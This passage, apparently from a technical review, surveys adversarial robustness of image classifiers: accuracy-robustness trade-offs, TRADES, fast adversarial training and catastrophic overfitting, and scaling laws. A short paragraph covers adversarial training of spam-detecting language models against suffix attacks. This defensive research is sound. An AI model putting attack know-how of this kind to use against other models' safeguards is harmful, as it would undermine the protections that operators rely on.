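In this example the classes overlap, because the noise can push a weak feature to any value. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that photographs are different. An attacker can turn two images into the same image only if no pixel value differs by more than 2ε. They therefore measured, for every training image, the distance in the maximum norm to the nearest image of another class:

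| Data | Budget ε | Distance needed (2ε) | Smallest distance found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

If the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. These distances can't change faster than the input does, so the classifier also has a smooth input surface. Smoothness is therefore compatible with perfect accuracy, at least in principle.

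But Yang and colleagues' measurements don't show that photographs differ from Tsipras and colleagues' example. Among 50,000 points drawn from that example with d = 10,000, the two closest points from different classes would be about 4.4 apart, some 36 times the required 0.12. They would be this far apart because random points in a space with many dimensions almost always are. Yet no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on new points from the example. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution.

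Human vision is a better argument because it shows that high robust accuracy is possible. People still recognize a photograph after an invisible change. But it doesn't show that a robust classifier can also reach the last few points of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use fragile features that people ignore.

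### Is the network too simple?

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example where the cost comes from the classifier, not the data. Every input number is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 51 percent of the time. With 22,500 numbers, the sign of their sum is right about 99.87 percent of the time. The sum is typically 450 toward the correct label, but an attacker who changes each number by up to 0.5 can shift it by 11,250. A linear classifier can limit this damage only by using few of the numbers, which makes it inaccurate.

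Rounding each number to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding removes the attack, so a slightly more complex classifier is both accurate and robust. This works because the data have only two values, whereas photographs have many. Thermometer encoding, which also rounds pixel values to discrete levels, had no robust accuracy once attackers adapted to it.

In a second example from Nakkiran, one small input number reveals the answer, while the others encode it as a problem that takes exponential time to solve. An ordinary classifier reads the answer directly. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to solve the problem.

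The theorem by Morris and colleagues, described earlier, shows that with no limit on complexity, the robust decision boundary stays close to the most accurate one. They call this closeness geometric accuracy and measure it by the largest distance between the two boundaries within a bounded region, not by the share of answers that change.

A small shift in the boundary can still change many answers. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have zero robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255, so every image they classify correctly lies within that distance of their boundary. If the most accurate boundary runs equally close to the images, moving it by that much could change any of the answers. The theorem's limit for smooth boundaries also grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues' result covers every classifier, not only linear ones as Morris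 and colleagues describe it. The two theorems don't conflict, because in Tsipras and colleagues' example a boundary shift of 0.06 is enough to change nearly every answer.

Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8 percent of its training images, and about 93 percent of them under attack. On new images, these figures were 83.5 and 43.5 percent. The network had enough capacity to be accurate and robust on its training images, but it generalized poorly to new ones.

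### Are there too few examples?

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, each class has a fixed pattern, and each input is its class's pattern plus noise.

Suppose an input has 10,000 numbers, each with a signal of size 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 6. A classifier can use a single labelled example as a template, multiplying it number by number with each new input and adding up the results. Most of the noise cancels in the sum, so clean accuracy is about 99.7 percent. But the template is mostly noise, and its entries have an average absolute value of 4.9. An attacker who can change each input number by up to 0.25 can exploit all of these entries, which cuts accuracy to about 28 percent. Averaging five examples makes the template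 less noisy and raises accuracy under the same attack to about 99 percent.

Schmidt and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d for any learning method, even when one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. In this model, robustness requires more data but doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how a shortage of data can also lower clean accuracy. One case is a linear model whose three weights have true values of 1, 0 and 1, and whose training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. From the single example (0, 0, 1), it learns the weights 0, 0 and 1. Adding the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1, changes the learned weights to 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If the second input varies more than the first, with an average square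 of 10 instead of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

The true model fits the added example perfectly, but the example still made the learned model worse. One more suitable example would determine all three weights and remove the error. Adversarial training likewise adds correctly labelled examples that may make the network's predictions worse where it has little other data.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were very few examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but began to lower it as they added more. Both trends could be parts of one curve. As the training set grew, adversarial training would first raise clean accuracy by making up for missing data, then lower it, and eventually lower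 it only slightly. Neither study had enough data to show whether the loss would disappear.

Other evidence also suggests that data are a large part of the problem:

- Robust self-training uses an ordinary network to label extra images and then trains a robust network on everything. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the cost in clean accuracy for linear regression without noise in the targets. On CIFAR-10 it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of training set.
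- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helps networks generalize. On house numbers, Yang and colleagues used it with a version of robust self-training that had no extra images. The gap in clean accuracy to ordinary training fell from 3.5 to 1.5 points, and robust accuracy rose from 51.4 to 55.2 percent.

### Setting the price with TRADES

Most defences let their users choose how much accuracy to give up. TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, does this with a single number. It starts from the split described earlier, in which robust error is natural error on clean images plus boundary error on images near the decision boundary. TRADES replaces each part with a loss that gradient descent can lower:

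loss(f(x), y) + β × max over δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) is the network's predicted probabilities, y is the correct label, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards answers that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct. The second term doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. A larger β puts more weight on stability.

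For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 20 steps of PGD as the attack, Zhang and colleagues measured:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, the gain in robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost steadily shrinks. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 6.4 points of robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 3 to 5 gains less than half a point. On handwritten digits there is hardly any trade-off. Over the same range of β, robust accuracy rose from 91.1 to 95.7 percent and clean accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 99.2 percent.

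Whether a high β is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. If all mistakes are equally harmful, β = 5 is better than β = 0.1 only when attackers alter more than about 28 percent of the images. Few systems face that many attacks, so a high β makes sense mainly where a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

### Recent attempts to lower the price

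In *Robust Alignment* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues looked at training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation budget is enough to change the network's prediction. Attacking these images less strongly during training hardly affected the network's final robustness, but clean accuracy was highest when their perturbation was small. Weakening the attack on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

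Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a small, fixed perturbation for images near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of an image, attacks both and blends the results. It then penalizes any difference between the network's output for this blend and the same blend of its outputs for the two copies before the attack. For small perturbations, this penalizes the second and higher derivatives of the output, so it is another way to straighten the input surface.

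These are the results under AutoAttack, in percent:

| Network and data | Adversarial training, clean | RAAT, clean | Adversarial training, robust | RAAT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92 | 83.69 | 46.74 | 47.94 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.49 | 87.54 | 50.96 | 51.76 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.56 | 58.53 | 25.02 | 25.65 |

Both accuracies improve slightly. An ordinary ResNet-18 scores about 94 percent on CIFAR-10, so RAAT recovers less than one of the roughly 11 points lost to adversarial training.

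Another approach starts from an accurate pretrained network and changes as little of it as possible. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, update only the 5 percent of weights that receive the largest gradients under attack. On a large image transformer, this gave higher robust accuracy than updating every weight, and 3 points more clean accuracy than LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead. They argue that robustness depends on these few weights. However, setting them to zero cut clean accuracy from 85.0 to 29.8 percent and robust accuracy from 43.6 to 3.7 percent, so these weights matter for ordinary classification too.

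Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to overlap between classes inside the network. Their method, *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, is meant to remove the part of each image's scores that is shared with the nearest image of another class, and they report better clean and robust accuracy. But their formula multiplies all of an image's scores by a single number, which doesn't separate them from the neighbour's. Any gain probably comes from how this rescaling affects training.

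### Why noise costs less

Zhang and colleagues also compared adversarial training with a method that keeps the network's output stable under Gaussian noise on the input. The results are for CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.29% | about 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Adversarial | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
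| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

The noise lowers clean accuracy by less than a point, but it gives almost no protection against attacks. Tsipras and colleagues' example shows why the two go together. With d = 10,000, a typical input lies a Euclidean distance of 3 from the boundary of the classifier that averages the weak features. An attack that changes every feature by 0.06 can move the input a distance of 6 directly towards the boundary. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 has the same typical length, but its component in that direction is only about 0.06. Blurring the loss with this noise leaves the boundary where it was, so training does not push the classifier to give up the weak features. Even with a standard deviation of 1, the average of the weak features is right for 98.3 percent of noisy inputs, compared with 95 percent for the strong feature.

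Strong noise lowers clean accuracy because blurring removes detail that the network needs. On ImageNet, the noise required for a large certified radius cut clean accuracy to 44 percent. With noise on the weights, the loss on clean inputs can grow quickly as the noise increases. In the two-weight network, training with noise leaves a loss of σ⁴, which is 0.0001 for σ = 0.1 and 0.0081 for σ = 0.3.

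Mild weight noise can improve accuracy on new data because it favours simpler functions. Büchel and colleagues' clothing classifier became slightly more accurate after training either with noise or against attacks on its weights, so worst-case training does not always reduce accuracy. An attack on the weights applies the same change to every image. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, changing each weight by up to 10 percent lowers the average score of the correct class by at most 10 percent, whereas an attack on the inputs reverses the sign of that average.

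Training with noise can still reduce accuracy if the chip turns out to have little noise. At a noise level of 0.05, it lowered the accuracy of Yao and colleagues' small image transformer from 86.28 to 84.98 percent, although it helped at higher levels. According to the blurring argument, there is little to gain at low noise because the rise in average loss is proportional to σ², so halving the noise cuts the rise to a quarter.

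Accuracy fell even though the training noise matched the noise in use, and keeping the original weights would have given a better result. The retraining itself probably erased something useful that the network had learned. Also training the noisy network to match the original network's outputs more than made up for the loss.

Training for much more noise than the chip produces lowers clean accuracy more. The same transformer, trained at a noise level of 0.20 and then run without noise, scored 69.59 percent, at least 16 points below the original network. Training it to match the original's outputs and attention raised this to 79.29 percent.

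## The cost in computation and what fails when it is cut

Adding random noise takes almost no extra computation per training step, but adversarial training with ten attack steps takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Using a single attack step reduces this to about twice as much. But the network can then suddenly lose all its robustness, because its loss surface becomes curved so that one step no longer finds harmful perturbations. On CIFAR-10, more computation increases robustness, but slowly, and robust accuracy is predicted to level off at about 90 percent.

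### Counting passes

For each update, an ordinary training program runs a batch forward through the network to get the loss, then backward to get the slopes. Counting these forward-backward passes gives a rough price for each method:

| Training | Passes per update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 |
| Noise injection | About 1 |
| SAM | 2 |
| K attack steps on the inputs or the weights | K + 1 (11 for K = 10) |

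*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule that training with K attack steps takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. It cites an ImageNet network whose 30-step training took 31 times as much computation and ran on 128 graphics processors. The rule slightly overestimates training time. The paper's own CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train normally and 5,418 minutes with seven attack steps, which is 6.9 times as long instead of 8.

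An attack step takes less computation than an ordinary update because it needs only the slopes for the image, not those for the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure this computation in forward passes. An ordinary update is equivalent to 3 forward passes, since its backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as its forward pass, and an attack step is equivalent to 2. Their ten-step version of TRADES takes 27 in total, nine times as much as an ordinary update.

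The count also excludes the number of updates a method needs and the size of the network. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 500 million images, equivalent to 10,000 passes through the original training set. Noise injection adds little computation per update, but retraining a large model such as Phi-3-mini can still take days on many processors. After training, randomized smoothing needs thousands of runs of the network to certify a single image.

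### Reusing gradients

Shafahi and colleagues avoid separate attack passes by using one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, then updating the weights and the perturbation together. They repeat each batch m times so that the perturbation can build up over several steps, and divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total work the same.

With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes. The network reached 86.0 percent clean accuracy and 46.8 percent robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3 and 45.8 percent for seven-step training.

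The method makes training less varied because the network trains on each image in fewer separate epochs. Raising m from 2 to 10 lowered clean accuracy from 91.5 to 83.9 percent. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, the method reached 31.8 percent robust accuracy, while ordinary two-step adversarial training reached 36.3 percent but took 3.5 times as long.

### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, cut PGD to a single step from a random start, which takes two passes per update. For CIFAR-10, the step is 10 levels instead of 2. They also used 16-bit arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls once during training. The table shows how long each method took to reach about 45 percent robust accuracy:

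| Training | Epochs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven steps, original settings | 205 | 4,966 |
| Gradient reuse, original settings | 205 | 674 |
| Seven steps, faster settings | 10 | 17.5 |
| Gradient reuse, faster settings | 80 | 17.4 |
| One step, faster settings | 15 | 6.3 |

Most of the speedup came from the faster settings and a different network, which together made seven-step training 284 times as fast. Switching to a one-step attack sped it up only by a further factor of 2.8. With more epochs, seven-step training also reached a higher robust accuracy, 50.7 percent after 69 minutes, compared with 46.1 percent after 12 minutes for one-step training.

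On ImageNet, single-step training took 12 hours and gradient reuse took 52. Both gave about 43 percent robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 2/255, but clean accuracy was 60.9 percent with single-step training and 64.4 percent with gradient reuse.

Single-step training can give real robustness. Wong and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy of small networks that classify handwritten digits, for perturbations of up to 0.1. It was 96.8 percent after single-step training and 96.7 percent after training with 40 steps.

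### Catastrophic overfitting

Without the random start, the same single-step training on CIFAR-10 ended with 85.2 percent clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Robustness disappears within a few epochs, even on the training images, whereas in the robust overfitting described earlier it declines gradually and only on new images.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports such a collapse in a ResNet-18. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1 percent to zero, while accuracy against the single-step attack used in training rose from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. A developer who tested only with the single-step attack would think the network had become twice as robust.

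*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a collapsed network against single-step attacks of different sizes. The network failed at some sizes, such as 2 levels, but did well at others, such as 6. It had learned to resist certain step sizes rather than the whole range within the budget.

A simple curve shows how this defeats a single-step attack. Suppose that, t levels along the attack direction, an image's loss is

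0.1 + 0.1t(8 − t).

The slope at the image is 0.8 per level, so a straight-line prediction puts the loss at 6.5 after 8 levels. The actual loss there is 0.1, the same as at the start, so there is no error to correct by training on that point. Halfway along, at 4 levels, the loss is 1.7, which with two classes means a wrong answer. PGD with steps of 2 levels reaches that halfway point in two steps.

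Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this bending with gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the surface does not bend. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

Even a one-layer network with four filters failed this way when one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

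### Why a random start helps, and when it fails

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start helps by making the perturbations shorter on average, about 7 levels instead of 8. This is a simpler explanation than that of Wong and colleagues, who thought it helped by making the training attacks more varied. Single-step training with a step of 7 levels and no randomness did just as well, with 45.4 percent robust accuracy compared with 45.6 percent for the random start. Multi-step training also worked equally well with every perturbation forced to the corners of the allowed region, which removed much of the variety.

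A slightly shorter step only raises the perturbation budget at which training collapses. The random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255. Training with gradient reuse or two-step PGD also collapsed at larger budgets. On ImageNet, however, single-step training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

Noise may also help by making the loss surface more linear. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) compared four ways of altering the training images, and only adding noise increased gradient alignment.

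### Remedies and their price

Stopping training at the first sign of collapse is the remedy that needs the least computation. Wong and colleagues detected collapse by running a five-step attack on one training batch. Without a random start, stopping this way kept robust accuracy at 38.9 percent, but the shorter training left clean accuracy at only 71.1 percent.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a penalty on low gradient alignment. The penalty prevented collapse even at a budget of 32/255, but made single-step training about three times as slow. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) later reported that single-step training with this penalty took 3.0 hours, longer than the 2.3 hours for the ten-step training it was meant to replace.

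Teymourian and colleagues get a similar measure with almost no extra computation. They compare the gradient used to design the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, which training already computes for the weight update. In one run, this measure began to fall about 50 batches before the single-step and PGD accuracies visibly diverged.

Their method, SORA, uses the two gradients to choose the step size. Let r be the slope along the attack direction after the step, divided by the slope before it. The largest allowed step is

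0.02/(1 − r),

up to a cap of twice the budget. On a straight surface r is 1, so the cap applies. In the example above, the slope has reversed after 8 levels, so r is −1 and the limit is 0.01, or about 2.6 levels. The loss there is 1.5, so training would now see most of the damage. In practice, SORA averages r over recent batches and draws each pixel's step at random below the limit.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step almost throughout, so adapting the step hardly mattered. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept adjusting the step and reached 35.5 percent robust accuracy, while two earlier remedies ended below 2 percent. Removing the adaptive limit cut accuracy against ten-step PGD from 45.6 to 17.2 percent, while removing the random draw cut it only to 45.4 percent. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that the size of the step matters more than how much it varies.

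You and Lee change the loss instead of the attack. Cross-entropy can bend only so much as the network's scores change. If d is the change in the scores under attack, the loss on the attacked image is therefore at most

clean loss + d · (slopes of the clean loss with respect to the scores) + ¼‖d‖².

Training minimizes this quadratic upper bound on the loss. Suppose the scores for the right and wrong classes are 2 and 0, and the attack changes them to 1 and 1. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.69, and the bound is 0.87. If the attack instead changes them to 3 and −1, the loss falls to 0.02 but the bound is still 0.39. Minimizing the bound therefore also discourages the network from becoming more confident under attack, as collapsed networks often do.

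These are You and Lee's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracies are in percent, robust accuracy is under AutoAttack, and the hours are for training without the bound, which added 0.3 hours:

| Training | Hours | Clean | Robust | Clean, with bound | Robust, with bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 0.86 | 84.32 | 43.34 | 71.13 | 38.48 |
| One step, alignment penalty | 3.02 | 82.93 | 45.75 | 79.75 | 47.33 |
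| One step, stored perturbations | 0.89 | 81.48 | 48.41 | 80.45 | 48.35 |
| Ten steps | 2.34 | 81.53 | 48.33 | 80.24 | 49.91 |

The bound usually improves robustness but somewhat reduces clean accuracy. With the random-start method, it reduces both. According to You and Lee, this method may find such poor attacks that smoothing the surface around them is misleading. The bound generally flattened the input surface, lowering the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. Because You and Lee kept each network's best checkpoint, the table doesn't show whether the bound prevents a collapse.

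The method in the third row may matter more. It starts each attack from the perturbation it stored for the same image in an earlier epoch, which spreads a multi-step attack over many epochs. It matches ten-step training in well under half the time, but it must store a perturbation for every image.

Other recent work looks for the cause inside the network. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. Here the trigger is the single-step perturbation, which becomes a clue to the right class. This would explain why accuracy under that attack can exceed clean accuracy. Their remedies include fine-tuning the collapsed network and suppressing unusually large weights. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class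 Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

### What more computation buys

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial images from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted the formula

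loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of images, and the loss mixes clean and attacked performance. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Better images lower E.

With good images, the best way to use extra computation is to increase the network's size and the number of images at about the same rate, so 100 times the computation should go to a network about ten times as large and about ten times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Using 79 million weights instead of 267 million, with the same computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.7 to 71.6 percent. A larger run produced the 73.71 percent network that still leads RobustBench's list.

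Further gains would probably take far more computation. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. The best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. Because the estimate extends the trend almost a billionfold beyond the data, the exact figure is unreliable. It also assumes current methods, so better algorithms could change it.

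Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the ceiling to attacks that change what an image shows. Three members of their team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else, such as a horse into another animal. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5 percent, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 percent.

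This makes it plausible that perfect accuracy at 8/255 is impossible, but the human study was small and its participants were not independent. The participants also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so the attack doesn't explain all of their errors.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the success rate of attacks on vision models fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. But that rate is an average over random perturbations, masks and natural corruptions, and does not include PGD, so it is weak evidence about worst-case attacks.

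For language models that detect spam, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated how much computation adversarial training needs to cut a suffix attack's success rate to 10 percent. The computation grew roughly as the 0.6th power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Here too, training against a weaker attack that takes less computation was not enough, and training against one that tries random tokens never reached the target at any model size.

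Developers can also use extra computation when the model runs. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can greatly improve robustness, but only if training has already taught the model to apply its security rules to attacked inputs.

### Updating fewer weights

Sparse adversarial fine-tuning, the method described earlier that updates about 5 percent of a pretrained network's weights, saves memory but no time. Wang and colleagues spend one epoch of adversarial training on choosing the weights, then freeze the rest. They measured these costs and accuracies for the image transformer ViT-B on CIFAR-10:

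| Weights updated | Peak memory | Seconds per update | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.55 GiB | 1.118 | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| Selected 4 percent | 5.58 GiB | 1.114 | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| Added low-rank matrices (LoRA) | 6.13 GiB | 1.629 | 79.51% | 38.63% |

Freezing weights cuts peak memory by 15 percent because the program no longer stores their gradients and optimizer data. But every attack step still runs through the whole network, and the backward pass still computes all the gradients. The epoch spent choosing weights adds about 2.5 percent to a 40-epoch run. Training low-rank corrections for analog chips also requires running the full network.

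Sparse training made ViT-B slightly more robust, but on ViT-S and Swin-B it lowered robust accuracy by 2 to 3 points and clean accuracy by about 5. But on Tiny ImageNet, its robust accuracy was 14.3 percent, close to the 14.9 percent from updating every weight and well above LoRA's 4.9 percent.

The choice of weights could probably be improved. When Wang and colleagues repeated the selection after ten epochs, only 56 percent of the chosen weights were the same. They did not test whether updating the selection during training would help.
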